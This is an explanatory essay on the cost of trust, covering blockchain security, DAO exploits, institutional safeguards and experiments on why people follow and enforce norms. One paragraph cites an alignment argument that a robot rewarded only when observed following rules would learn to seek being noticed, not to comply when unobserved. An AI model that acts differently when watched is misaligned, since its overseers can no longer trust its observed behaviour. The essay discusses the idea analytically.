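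Longer waits make protection cheaper. If the payments and the wait together last a week, security against a $10 billion theft costs about $478 billion a year, still more than the United States spends on police, courts and prisons. The formula may also overstate the attacker's costs, because he collects the rewards for the blocks he adds. Budish shows that these rewards would cover the attacker's entire outlay under ideal conditions, which he considers unrealistic.

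Bitcoin miners were earning about $250,000 per block when Budish wrote. By his formula, that would deter only thefts of up to about $5 million, yet nobody had carried out such an attack. He suggests that attackers stand to lose more than their running costs, because mining chips are useless for almost anything else and an attack that destroyed confidence in Bitcoin would destroy their value too. He puts the total value of the chips in use at about $12.5 billion. Including that loss makes security roughly 2,500 times cheaper. But the protection then depends on the threat of a general collapse, which would also ruin honest users and would be welcome to anyone who had bet against the currency.

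Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, is designed to punish only the guilty. Participants put down deposits, and the protocol can confiscate the deposit of anyone who signs two contradictory blocks. This could work against an attacker with less than two thirds of the deposits, if the network is reliable enough. An attacker with two thirds or more in effect controls how the protocol enforces its rules, so he can withdraw his money before he is punished, and only people outside the protocol can stop him.

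A bank's guards can call the police, and a court can imprison the robbers afterwards, so the bank doesn't need enough guards to defeat every possible gang. One police force protects many banks, and a threat that deters people seldom has to be carried out. The cost per transaction therefore falls as honest business grows, whereas a blockchain has to spend more as the possible theft gets larger. Budish estimates the cost of trust in American finance at roughly $1 trillion a year by adding the country's spending on police, courts and prisons to the value its financial industry produces. This is at most about 0.1 per cent of the value of the transactions, even though much of the spending is unrelated to preventing financial theft.

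Budish's model includes a court that always sees who cheated and always enforces the contract, so it leaves out the problem of keeping the court honest. It therefore compares a system in which people trust nobody with one in which they trust the judges. Trust among selfish people is not always expensive. Budish also considers repeated dealings, in which a cheat loses the whole future value of the relationship and an established partner needs no further payment to stay honest. Blockchain security is expensive because an anonymous attacker can leave without losing anything beyond what the attack cost, whereas the traders who used the law merchant, though just as selfish, had to come back to the same fair.

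Designing against every participant may still be worthwhile for people who share no court. In *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability* (2017), the computer scientist Nick Szabo argues that institutions exclude many potential participants when they depend on local laws, customs or language. On this view, a blockchain's great inefficiency as a computer is acceptable because the design lets strangers in different countries deal with one another.

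### Organisations run by code

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its money and voting rules in programs on a blockchain. One of the first, called The DAO, raised about $150 million in 2016 to invest in projects chosen by its members. Under its terms, the code took priority over any description of it in ordinary language. In June, an attacker noticed that the program paid out a withdrawal before reducing the member's balance, so he could withdraw the same money repeatedly. He took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, or roughly a third of the fund.

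The designers had assumed that the code matched what the members had agreed to. Under the terms as written, the attacker could claim he had only used the rules. A built-in delay kept him from spending what he had taken for several weeks, and in July most of the Ethereum community adopted a new version of the record that returned the money to the investors. A minority refused on principle and kept the old version, now called Ethereum Classic. It later suffered several of the majority attacks that Budish describes, some of which rewrote thousands of blocks.

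Beanstalk, a DAO that issued a digital currency, failed in April 2022 although its voting rules worked as written. An attacker borrowed about $1 billion for the duration of a single transaction, used it to acquire more than two thirds of the votes, approved his own proposal to hand over the organisation's funds, and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $180 million, of which he kept less than half. Its designers had assumed that anyone with that many votes would have a lasting interest in its success, as a shareholder does in a company, but the attacker needed his votes only for a moment. Beanstalk reopened that August with a small group of keyholders in charge of changes, so its users had to trust particular people again.

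Polymarket, a betting site, records its bets on a blockchain, but no program can observe whether two governments have made a deal. When users dispute a result, holders of a token called UMA vote on it. Those who vote with the majority earn a reward, and the others pay a penalty. The system's designers assumed that voters would choose the truth because each would expect the others to do so. But the rewards only give voters a reason to match the majority, and one very large holder can change what others expect the majority to be. In March 2025, a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April paid out as "yes", although the two countries had not signed one. According to press reports, a single holder had cast about a quarter of the votes. Users had bet about $7 million, and Polymarket refused to give refunds. Later that year, UMA began allowing only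 users on an approved list to propose results.

By the end of 2025, some large DAOs were relying more on ordinary institutions or voting less. Members of Uniswap, which runs an automated currency exchange, voted to adopt a legal form created by the state of Wyoming. Jupiter, another exchange, suspended its members' votes until 2026, citing a breakdown of trust. In December 2025, Byrnes wrote that DAOs had achieved little of note in a decade apart from projects on the blockchain itself. That exception is large, since Uniswap's programs have exchanged enormous sums for years without anyone having to trust a broker. They can do this because they handle only what the blockchain can record.

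### The regress of trust

Byrnes argues that designing against every participant becomes much harder when an institution has to deal with the physical world. A burglar alarm protects a house only if the company that installed it is honest. If the owner relies on the company's reputation, she must trust the people who vouch for it, and they could be working with the company. The same problem arises throughout a state. The people with access to weapons could agree to abolish their own taxes and raise everybody else's. The people who count votes could sell the result, and the programmers of the tax website could steal the revenue and flee the country. Byrnes concludes that extending security-minded design to a whole government and economy would be "beyond hopeless".

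The computer systems support part of this argument. The backup service needed an honest gatekeeper, and Ethereum needs outside help against an attacker with two thirds of the deposits. These systems also have an easier task than a government because they deal mostly with messages that a machine can check, whereas a tax office has to find out whether a restaurant bought the flour it claims to have bought.

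But the regress means only that some trust is always necessary. Security-minded design would be pointless if every safeguard needed as much honesty as it replaced, but several old and ordinary safeguards need much less. Double-entry bookkeeping records each transaction in two accounts, whose totals must match. A clerk who takes 500 from the till and changes only the cash account leaves the books out of balance. To hide the theft, she needs a second false entry, such as an invented purchase, which an auditor can compare with the supplier's records. This safeguard works even if the clerk is dishonest, but it requires an auditor who checks and a supplier who isn't part of the fraud.

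Accounts can also balance and still be false. Executives at WorldCom, an American telephone company, recorded billions of dollars of running costs as investments, which made the company look profitable. Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, and her team uncovered the fraud in 2002. They did some of the work at night to avoid attention, and continued after the finance director asked Cooper to postpone the audit. An auditor who cared only about her career could easily have agreed to wait, although Cooper may have feared blame if somebody else found the fraud first.

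The secret ballot makes even better use of dishonesty, because a voter who can't prove how she voted can take a bribe and then vote as she likes. Buying votes therefore achieves little, although a briber can still pay his opponents' supporters to stay at home, because he can see who turns up. Counting is also open to fraud, so many countries let rival parties watch it. This works even if all the observers are partisan, provided that they really are rivals and that somebody will act on their complaints.

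Banks often divide the combination of a vault between two employees, so that neither can open it alone. Many also require staff to take two consecutive weeks of leave, because a fraud that needs daily attention tends to come to light when someone else does the work. Under such rules a thief needs an accomplice, which makes the theft harder to arrange and more likely to be betrayed. The rules help less if everyone relies on the same information. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose wallet required several people's approval. The thieves had altered the web page on which the signatories checked the transfer, so the signatories approved it without knowing it was a theft.

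Separated powers do something similar for governments. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor who was demanding recordings of Nixon's conversations. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and gave up their posts, but Nixon needed only one willing official, and the third in line carried out the order. The public outcry then forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and the following July the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over the recordings. The court could not force him to obey, and he complied largely because Congress would probably have removed him if he had refused. Members of Congress had careers to protect, as Madison intended, and those careers depended on voters who cared whether a president obeyed a court.

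## The motive to follow and enforce norms

Nixon handed over his recordings largely because many voters cared whether a president obeyed a court, though few of them stood to gain from the ruling. The same concern seems to motivate honest auditors and indignant colleagues, and many chains of enforcement depend on them. Researchers disagree about where this concern comes from, how many people have it, and how much they will give up to act on it.

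### From approval to pride

Byrnes starts from the idea that the brain learns from rewards. Eating when hungry is innately rewarding, pain is innately punishing, and people come to want the things that lead to reward. He proposes that other people's approval is also innately rewarding, and calls this Approval Reward.

When a new tax clerk talks to a senior colleague she admires, she feels good if he seems pleased with her and bad if he seems displeased. The effect is strongest when they are paying attention to each other, and when she likes him or thinks he matters. Byrnes uses this effect to explain why thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

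The reward then spreads to similar situations, including imagined ones. The clerk can picture her colleague's approval when he is out of the room and feel a weaker version of the same pleasure. Byrnes thinks most people do this thousands of times a day, usually without noticing. Because thinking about herself now brings to mind how others see her, she comes to want to be the sort of person they would admire, and she takes pride in counting the cash correctly even when the office is empty.

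The same desire also leads people to enforce norms. If the people someone admires value honesty, she can associate herself with honesty by criticising a thief as well as by refusing to steal. She can also enjoy the thought of their approval before any of them hears what she did.

This last step has a gap. Punishing a thief shows that you value honesty only if people already understand punishment that way, and they can't learn to unless someone punishes first. Byrnes answers that people turn against anyone who makes their lives worse, so a clerk who loses her bonus because of a thief will be angry whether or not anyone approves. Onlookers learn that anger at a person usually signals dislike of what he did, and after that people can use anger to show what they value. Byrnes admits that he has not worked out how the brain reclassifies a friend as an enemy.

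*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* contrasts this with a robot whose programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices it following a rule. The paper predicts that the robot would learn to want to be noticed following rules, which would give it no reason to follow them when unobserved. It suggests that people differ because their reward system responds to thoughts as well as events, so a clerk who plans a theft feels the disapproval while she is planning it.

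People clearly enjoy approval and feel pride and shame, but the mechanism Byrnes proposes to explain this is a hypothesis. He places it in small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, but nobody has identified those cells. He also attributes compassion, status-seeking and norm-following to a single circuit, though he concedes that several separate circuits could produce all three. He argues from general principles of neuroscience and from the range of everyday behaviour the mechanism would explain. Both are reasons to take the hypothesis seriously, but an explanation this flexible is also hard to refute.

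### Two older explanations

The economists Ernst Fehr, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles attribute much the same behaviour to what they call strong reciprocity. A strong reciprocator cooperates with people who cooperate and punishes people who don't, even when he loses by it and cannot expect to make up the loss later. Players in the repeated games, by contrast, retaliate only because it is their best reply. Bowles and Gintis argue in *A Cooperative Species* (2011) that groups with many strong reciprocators did better in wars and hard times, so the trait spread even though it put individuals at a disadvantage.

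Critics doubt that competition between groups was strong enough to outweigh those disadvantages. They suggest that our ancestors lived in small groups, where almost every act had later consequences, and that modern people apply the same instincts to strangers they will never see again. This dispute is about how the motive evolved. Even if anger evolved because it benefited the person who felt it, people can still be sincerely angry when they gain nothing from it.

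The anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts more weight on learning. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people survive by using techniques too complicated for anyone to invent alone, so they copy successful and prestigious people, often without understanding why a technique works. They pick up norms in the same way and come to value them for their own sake. Over many generations, communities that punished violators gave an advantage to people who learned the local rules quickly. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes the result as a set of largely automatic mental mechanisms for acquiring, complying with and enforcing norms. Young children seem to have similar mechanisms. In experiments by Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues (2008), three-year-olds who had learned a simple game protested when a puppet played it differently, although this harmed no one.

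The explanations overlap. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and so helped to pass norms on. That would make something like Byrnes's reward part of how cultural learning works. Morris and Cushman (2018) restated a range of theories of norm compliance in terms of reinforcement learning, the study of how rewards shape choices, so that researchers could see exactly where the theories differ.

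The three accounts do differ about what should happen when honesty is no longer rewarded. If the tax office's log stays broken for ten years while thieves get the promotions, Byrnes's clerk should stay honest as long as the people she admires would be ashamed of her for stealing. The promotions are the danger for her, because she may come to admire a successful thief. A strong reciprocator is bothered more by other people's cheating than by honesty becoming unprofitable. He would confront the thieves even at some loss to himself, and if that failed he might stop making an effort. On Henrich's view, the older clerks might keep the rules until they retired, while recruits copied the colleagues who were getting ahead, so the office would become corrupt as fast as its staff turned over.

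All three accounts predict a good deal of honesty on the first evening, and most experiments last about an hour. Experiments are therefore much better at showing that a motive exists than at showing which account of it is right.

### Waiting at a red light

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) tried to remove every ordinary reason for obeying a rule. They ran four sets of online experiments with 14,034 people, mostly Americans. Each participant had to move a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. Participants started with a dollar and lost five cents for every second they took. The researchers told participants that the rule was to wait until the light turned green, which took twelve seconds. They also made clear that the quickest participants would earn the most, and that nobody would punish or identify anyone who jumped the light.

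Seventy per cent of people waited at the traffic light. The figure fell to 58 per cent among those who first had to answer questions about how much they would earn by waiting and by not waiting. Those who waited gave up about half of what they could have earned. In an abstract version without a traffic light, the result was almost the same, at 60 per cent, so most people were not waiting just because they would do so on the road.

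In a later experiment, Gächter and colleagues added other motives one at a time, always after questions about the money:

| What happens to someone who jumps the light | Share who waited |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% |
| The Red Cross loses a $1 donation | 61% |
| The same, with a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% |
| The same, with a 90% chance of losing all earnings | 78% |

The small risk of a penalty had almost no effect. The large risk did have an effect, but more than half the participants waited even when there was no penalty. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people follow rules only when doing so benefits them.

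It is less clear why the participants waited. The experimenter had told them the rule, and some may have waited because they imagined he would want them to. Gächter and colleagues reply that every rule is a demand from somebody, so wanting to comply with one is what they meant to study. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment can't separate respect for rules from a wish for imagined approval. People more prone to shame were also more likely to wait, which is roughly what Byrnes would expect, though a role for shame is also compatible with other explanations of norm-following.

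Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, who devised the original traffic-light task, note that economists have proposed a similar desire to follow shared norms to explain why strangers help, trust and punish each other in experimental games. Evidence from those games shows that this desire depends heavily on other people.

### What other people do

Gächter and colleagues asked 159 people whether they would wait at a red light if various proportions of other participants did. Twenty per cent would wait regardless, 34 per cent would never wait, and 31 per cent would wait only if enough others did. The rest showed no consistent pattern. Results were similar when the researchers varied how many others disapproved of jumping the light instead of how many jumped it.

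Watching others had a similar effect. In another experiment, participants saw the recorded movements of up to six earlier players. About 77 per cent waited when they saw nobody else, and seeing a group in which everyone waited raised that share only slightly. Adding one rule-breaker to a group lowered the share by about 8 percentage points, and when all six players failed to wait, 55 per cent of participants still did. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, also found that seeing others break a rule made people more likely to break it.

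These figures can be used to estimate roughly what would happen if everyone kept adjusting to everyone else. In the hypothetical questions, about 28 per cent would wait if hardly anyone else did, and 56 per cent if nearly everyone did. If the response rises in a straight line between those points, a population that starts with 60 per cent waiting would fall to about 46 per cent, then 41, and settle near 38. But when people watched others, the share who waited ranged from about 55 to 80 per cent, and the same calculation ends with nearly three quarters waiting. Order therefore looks fragile when people answer hypothetical questions and fairly robust when they watch others. The calculation assumes that people respond to each other over many rounds, which they could not do in either experiment.

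In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr had studied the same pattern in a setting where free riding hurts other people. They put 44 Swiss students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Every token a student put into a common project paid 0.4 to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 and the contributor lost 0.6. If everyone contributed everything, each would finish with 32, but any student could do better by keeping his own tokens.

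Each student filled in a table stating how much he would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. The answers could affect real earnings, because the experimenters used one randomly chosen member's table to work out the payments. Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirty per cent were free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Later studies with many more participants have tended to find more conditional cooperators, around 60 per cent, and fewer free riders, around 20 per cent.

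Most of the conditional cooperators gave a little less than the others' average. A group made up only of such people would therefore gradually stop cooperating, even if none of them meant to free ride.

### Paying to punish

Byrnes's account of social order also depends on people being willing to enforce norms even when they lose something by doing so. Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, tested this with 240 students in Zurich, using the same game with 20 units and the same returns. For six rounds the students could only contribute. For another six, they could also punish one another after seeing what each had given, and each unit a punisher spent took three from the target. The groups changed after every round, so nobody met the same person twice.

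A selfish player would never punish under these conditions. Sigmund (2007) points out that punishment might reform a free rider, but only the free rider's future partners would benefit. Yet 84 per cent of the students punished somebody at least once, and about a third did so more than five times in six rounds. Most of the punishment came from people who had given more than average and fell on people who had given less. Roughly three quarters of the students contributed at least 15 of their 20 units in the last round with punishment, while roughly three quarters contributed 5 or less in the last round without it. Fehr and Gächter concluded that people punished because free riding made them angry.

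People also punish more in front of an audience. Robert Kurzban, Peter DeScioli and Erin O'Brien (2007) found that participants spent more on punishing a stranger's selfishness when other people would learn about it. This supports Byrnes's claim that people punish partly to be seen to hold the right values, but people who only wanted a useful reputation would do the same. The anonymous punishment that Fehr and Gächter found is harder to explain by selfishness alone.

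The philosopher Francesco Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?*, objected that such behaviour is hard to find outside the laboratory. In the small societies that anthropologists describe, people rarely take on the burden of punishing someone alone. They gossip about him, mock him or avoid him, which takes little effort or risk, or they agree on a punishment and share the risk. If Guala is right, a clerk may be glad to see a thief dismissed and happy to snub him in the canteen, but unwilling to risk her job by reporting him. An office would then need an institution to receive complaints and protect the people who make them.

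People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free riders. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter, 2008) reports a similar game with 1,120 people, mostly students, in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. When players could punish, the average contribution was 18 units out of 20 in Boston and less than 6 in Athens. In some cities, including Athens, Muscat and Riyadh, many players punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. In some places, players punished high contributors as much as low contributors, and punishment did not increase cooperation.

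Some of the punishment of cooperators was probably revenge, since a free rider who had just been punished could guess that a generous player was responsible. Some players may also have resented people whose generosity made them look bad. Cooperators were punished more often in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. A comparison of 16 cities can't show whether weak institutions produce such attitudes or the attitudes weaken the institutions. But the results show that social order requires more than people who are willing to pay to punish others, because people must also agree about who deserves punishment.

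### Lost wallets

Students in a laboratory know they are being studied. To avoid this problem, Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019), in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe*, had research assistants hand in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. An assistant would walk up to the reception desk of a bank, hotel, museum, post office or police station, say he had found the wallet in the street, and ask the employee to take care of it. Each transparent wallet held a key, a shopping list and business cards with an email address, and some also held about $13 in local money. Cohn and colleagues recorded whether the employee emailed the owner.

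Forty per cent of employees wrote to the owner when the wallet held no money, and 51 per cent did when it held some. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested a larger sum, about $94. In those countries, 46 per cent wrote when there was no money, 61 per cent when there was the smaller sum and 72 per cent when there was the larger. An employee who weighed only the gain against the risk should have been more tempted to keep the fuller wallet, unless she thought people were more likely to come looking for it.

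Concern for the owner explains part of the result, but probably not all of it. Leaving out the key, which was valuable only to him, reduced the response rate by about 9 percentage points. In surveys, people said keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, so employees may also have wanted to avoid thinking of themselves as thieves. That matches Byrnes's account of pride and self-image quite closely.

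The rates varied greatly between countries, from less than a fifth in China to about three quarters in Switzerland. But an employee who doesn't email the owner hasn't necessarily stolen the wallet. Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and also went back to try to recover the wallets. They got about as few emails as before but recovered many more wallets than they got emails, because employees had often kept the wallets safe and waited for the owner to return.

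### Is it 99 per cent?

Byrnes gives no source for his figure of 99 per cent, and he describes the remaining people as "sociopaths and similar". The figure is close to some estimates of how many people are not psychopaths, though these estimates depend on the test. Jeremy Coid and colleagues (2009) used a short version of the Psychopathy Checklist, in which an interviewer scores traits such as deceitfulness, impulsiveness and lack of remorse. Of 638 adults sampled from British households, 0.6 per cent reached the threshold for possible psychopathy. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined studies of the general population and estimated the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5 per cent across all methods, but 1.2 per cent in studies that used the full checklist.

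Even if the figure of 1 per cent is right, it doesn't measure how many people will break norms. The checklist identifies people with an extreme, lifelong combination of traits. A clerk can feel guilt, love her children and care what her friends think, and still take a bribe because she needs the money or believes that everyone takes them. Researchers who use the checklist in prisons usually find that most inmates score below the threshold for psychopathy. The traits also come in degrees, so 99 per cent of people may have some wish to follow norms, although it is often too weak to decide what they do.

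The experiments found much smaller numbers than 99 per cent. Gächter and colleagues found that about 23 per cent of their participants would wait at the light regardless of what others did or thought, and they treat this as a lower bound on respect for rules. Between 55 and 70 per cent waited when they had no information about others. Thirty per cent of Fischbacher's students never contributed. Fehr and Gächter's 84 per cent comes closest, but it counts anyone who punished even once, and participants paid only a small sum to punish and had no reason to fear retaliation.

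These experiments were not designed to test Byrnes's claim. The traffic-light rule was pointless, and many people who would ignore it would never steal from a till. Nobody had told Fischbacher's students that they ought to contribute, so the free riders broke no stated rule. A tax clerk, by contrast, has trained for her job, knows why the rules exist, and works among people whose opinion matters to her. Byrnes also says that a society can get "up to" 99 per cent of its people to adopt a norm, which allows for norms that far fewer people adopt. Nobody knows what share of officials would refuse a large bribe that could not be discovered, and it surely depends on the office and the bribe.

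The evidence fits the more modest claim that most people have some motive to follow norms for their own sake, that a minority follow them whatever others do, and that a large group will follow them if enough others do. This still counts against the view that only incentives matter. It also makes the motive less dependable than one might infer from the figure of 99 per cent, because most of the honest clerks in an office could become dishonest if enough of their colleagues did, even if none of them were psychopaths.

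However, order may not require nearly everyone to be honest. According to *The nature of human altruism* (2003), a minority of altruists can force a selfish majority to cooperate in some conditions, while in others a few egoists can lead many altruists to defect. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the same students cooperated when they could punish and stopped when they couldn't. Their cooperation depended on the rules, which an institution can change.

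### Whose norms, and towards whom

The wish for approval motivates people to do whatever their group approves of. Byrnes makes this point, and his examples of what a group might admire include ruthlessness as well as honesty. Frank Serpico, a New York police officer, refused to share in payoffs during the 1960s, and his colleagues distrusted him for it. Sharing in payoffs was a norm they expected one another to follow, and they enforced it on him. An official in such a department might take bribes partly because he wants his colleagues to think well of him.

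People will even enforce norms they don't believe in. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy (2009) had participants judge wines after hearing others' opinions. Those who had gone along with a mistaken majority criticised the one dissenter in public, but were kinder to him in private. Apparently they wanted to prove that their agreement had been sincere. A bad norm can survive this way after most people have privately stopped supporting it, since each of them sees only the others' public disapproval of dissent.

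The motive also depends on who is watching and who gets hurt. On Byrnes's account, the disapproval of someone who seems unimportant has little effect, and with an enemy the reward reverses, so provoking him becomes pleasant. Hume's party man, who ignores his opponents' complaints, fits this account. Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr (2006) found a similar bias in enforcement among two communities in Papua New Guinea. People could pay to punish someone who had shared money unfairly, and they did much more to protect victims who belonged to their own group than victims who belonged to the other. Officials who are scrupulous with their neighbours may therefore be willing to cheat a minority or a foreign government, and their friends may think no worse of them.

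Great power may also weaken the motive. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes has an optimist and a pessimist debate whether people would stay honest if they could never get caught. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes himself is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed, and that this might no longer deter him if discovery were impossible. The optimist replies that people also take pride in how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom will catch them. The pessimist answers that pride may still need occasional contact with people who can object, and that rulers without such contact often become cruel. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble, though even Lee's power was not absolute.

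## What happens when enforcement or trust is missing

Few people will ever have Lee's power, but whole cities have lost their police, and some taxpayers know that nobody will check what they pay. More is at stake in these cases than in a laboratory experiment, but they are harder to interpret, because whatever removes the police usually changes other things too.

A rise in crime is not enough to decide between the two accounts, because Byrnes also expects about one person in a hundred to break rules whenever they would benefit, and a few thousand thieves can rob many shops. It is more useful to know how many people started offending and which rules they broke.

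### Copenhagen without police

On 19 September 1944, the German occupiers dissolved the Danish police. Nationalmuseet, Denmark's national museum, says the occupiers saw the police as a potential military threat. The Germans arrested 1,967 officers, according to CPH Post (2014), and sent them to concentration camps. Most of the remaining officers went into hiding. The courts and prisons stayed open, but Denmark had no regular police until the German surrender the following May.

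Jørgen Trolle (1945) ran the public prosecutor's office in Copenhagen while the city had no police, and described the period in *Syv Maaneder uden Politi* ("Seven Months without Police"). Insurers told him that daily theft claims tripled almost at once, then fell within three or four weeks to about double the 1943 level. Losses grew even faster than the number of claims, because thieves now emptied whole flats. One businessman lost two typewriters in a night and two more the next night, and Trolle could only advise him to hire a guard.

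Robbery took longer to reach its peak:

| Period | Robberies reported in Copenhagen |
|---|---|
| 1939 (whole year) | 10 |
| 1943 (whole year) | 116 |
| November 1944 | about 100 |
| Second half of December 1944 | 114 |
| Second half of February 1945 | over 170 |
| March 1945 | 151 |
| April 1945 | 99 |

The 1945 figures include robberies by the resistance, about 60 of them in late February. Trolle was unsure why the number then fell. His best guess was that hardened criminals took the opportunity first, weaker people copied them after seeing it could be done, and some of the imitators lost interest once the situation was no longer new.

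Ordinary households as well as criminals were tempted to sell their ration coupons and claim to have lost them. To remove the profit from doing so, families who replaced lost coupons normally had to pay a fine of about the coupons' black-market price. When the police disappeared, nobody could collect the fines, and within a month the number of people reporting lost coupons had risen sixfold. The city then refused to issue new coupons until the applicant had paid. Because such claims had been rare, the increase could still have come from a small minority, but these people were not armed robbers, and they responded to the absence of fines much as an economist would expect.

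People kept to other rules better. Trolle noticed no great increase in minor public offences such as traffic violations, because passers-by stepped in to stop them. There were rumours of attacks on women, but hospitals admitted very few rape victims. Hardly anyone reported a sexual offence of any kind, which Trolle attributed to victims seeing no point in reporting, so his figures can't show whether such offences became more common. Trams and milk deliveries continued, and people joked about meeting robbers on the way home from an evening of bridge.

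The judges tried to compensate with much harsher sentences, which did little good. Trolle concluded that a high chance of being caught deters criminals more than a severe penalty that they will probably escape. This fits the deterrence inequality, but the chance of being caught had never been high. In 1943, the police solved about 7,000 of some 40,000 reported thefts and only 13 of just over 100 robberies. Removing even that modest risk seems to have made a large difference, although the police had also prevented crimes by patrolling.

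While the police were gone, citizens at first beat some of the thieves they caught or poured water over them. In late October the city set up an unarmed watch, which began with about 30 men on duty at a time and eventually had around a thousand members. It made some 3,300 arrests in half a year, about as many as the police normally made, but almost all were of people caught in the act, because the watch would not investigate crimes.

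This reluctance was mainly social and had little to do with money or danger. Many policemen regarded anyone who did their work as a strike-breaker, and police lawyers who could safely have helped Trolle stayed away because their colleagues would have disapproved. Trolle asked a friend to sound out the resistance leadership. In November its newspaper *Frit Danmark* declared that keeping the courts running was good patriotic work, and his office gradually found it easier to get help. People were willing to enforce the law once those they respected approved of it, as Byrnes's account would predict.

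The occupation is the strongest alternative explanation for the crime wave. Goods were scarce, weapons were common, and thieves could pose as resistance fighters or as men in German service. Robberies had already risen more than tenfold between 1939 and 1943, when the police were still at work. But scarcity built up over years, while theft claims tripled within days of the arrests, so the loss of the police probably explains most of that jump. How much the loss of the police contributed to the robberies of the following spring is harder to say, because the occupation was breaking down by then.

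### Police strikes

Montreal's police walked out on 7 October 1969 over pay. Time magazine reported that the officers due on duty at 8 a.m. went to a meeting instead, that the first bank had been robbed by 11:20, and that shops began to close by noon. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)* reports seven bank robberies, more than 30 armed hold-ups and more than 450 break-ins that day, though a press report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past gives at least ten bank robberies. The psychologist Steven Pinker, then a teenager in the city, later wrote in *The Blank Slate* (2002) that the day had destroyed his belief in anarchism.

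The Canadian Encyclopedia nevertheless describes the daytime as mostly peaceful. The worst violence came that evening, when taxi drivers protested against Murray Hill, a company with a monopoly on limousine services to the airport. A crowd of up to 800 attacked its garage and set fire to vehicles. Someone shot and killed a provincial policeman, and other people joined in looting nearby shops. The provincial parliament ordered the police back to work from midnight.

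The police strike allowed the crowd to overrun the garage, but it does not explain why the crowd wanted to. Montreal had already been through years of bombings, bank robberies and street protests, and J. A. Frank treats the conflict with Murray Hill as a violent labour dispute that began in 1968. The burglaries are more clearly a response to the strike, though a proper comparison would require the number on an ordinary Tuesday.

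Even so, most people in Montreal did not become burglars. If three different people took part in each of the roughly 490 break-ins and robberies, there were about 1,500 offenders in a city of 1.2 million, or one resident in 800. This is consistent with Byrnes's 99 per cent, and it shows how much damage a few people can do in the first hours without police. It is weaker evidence that the other residents were honest, because many were at work, shopkeepers had locked their doors, and the banks had put most of their cash in vaults.

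Economists have more data from Brazil, where, according to Marcelino Guerra, law-enforcement workers of various kinds went on strike more than 700 times between 1997 and 2017. Aziani (2022), in *What happens when the police go on strike?*, studied a strike in the north-eastern state of Ceará in early 2020. He used weekly homicide counts since January 2015 to forecast the number of homicides without a strike, then compared that with the actual number. Homicides rose by 110 to 250 per cent, depending on the model. Aziani tentatively estimates that each 1 per cent reduction in police presence led to 1.5 to 5 per cent more homicides. Cardoso and Resende (2018), in *Police and Crime*, also found a sizeable effect on homicides when they compared Brazilian municipalities between 2010 and 2014.

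More policing had the opposite effect in the same state. Mancha, Weintraub and Monteiro (2026) studied a selective rapid-response squad that Ceará introduced in different places at different times. They estimate that it reduced homicides by 57 per cent and robberies by 84 per cent. Arrests also fell, which suggests that the squad worked mainly by discouraging crime rather than by locking up more criminals.

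Most people would never consider murder, but Ceará has powerful gangs whose members already had people they wanted to kill, which may explain why homicides rose so much during the police strike. Some of the strikers, or killers linked to them, may also have added to the violence to put pressure on the government. Hooded officers occupied barracks during the strike, and somebody shot and wounded a senator who tried to break into one with an excavator. A forecast of homicides can't separate murders that the police would have deterred from murders that the conflict produced.

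Police strikes also do more than remove the threat of punishment, which makes them imperfect experiments. In both Montreal and Ceará, the people who normally enforced the law were openly defying it, giving everyone else a conspicuous example of rule-breaking. The experiments with traffic lights suggest that such examples matter.

### Taxes that nobody checks

A clearer test comes from a local tax of the Protestant church in Bavaria. Members are legally required to pay it, and they work out for themselves how much they owe based on their income. The church had never enforced the tax, and members knew this, so Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016), in *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance*, could treat whatever people paid as voluntary. They compared payments with what each person owed according to official tax records, and sent some members letters that introduced a risk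 of being checked or a reward for paying.

About a fifth of members paid at least what they owed, although they would have faced no consequences for paying nothing. The researchers considered this substantial voluntary compliance. But the other four fifths paid too little, and the threat of checks made more people pay. A tax office that relied entirely on intrinsic motives would fall far short of collecting what it was owed.

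Neither figure applies easily to an ordinary tax. Dwenger and colleagues note that the church encouraged members to pay extra as a donation, so some who paid in full may have wanted to support their parish and cared little about the rule. Conversely, people who would be ashamed to cheat the state may have ignored a small demand from a church they seldom attended. The experiment shows that a minority will pay a real tax without any threat, but not what share would pay income tax on the same terms.

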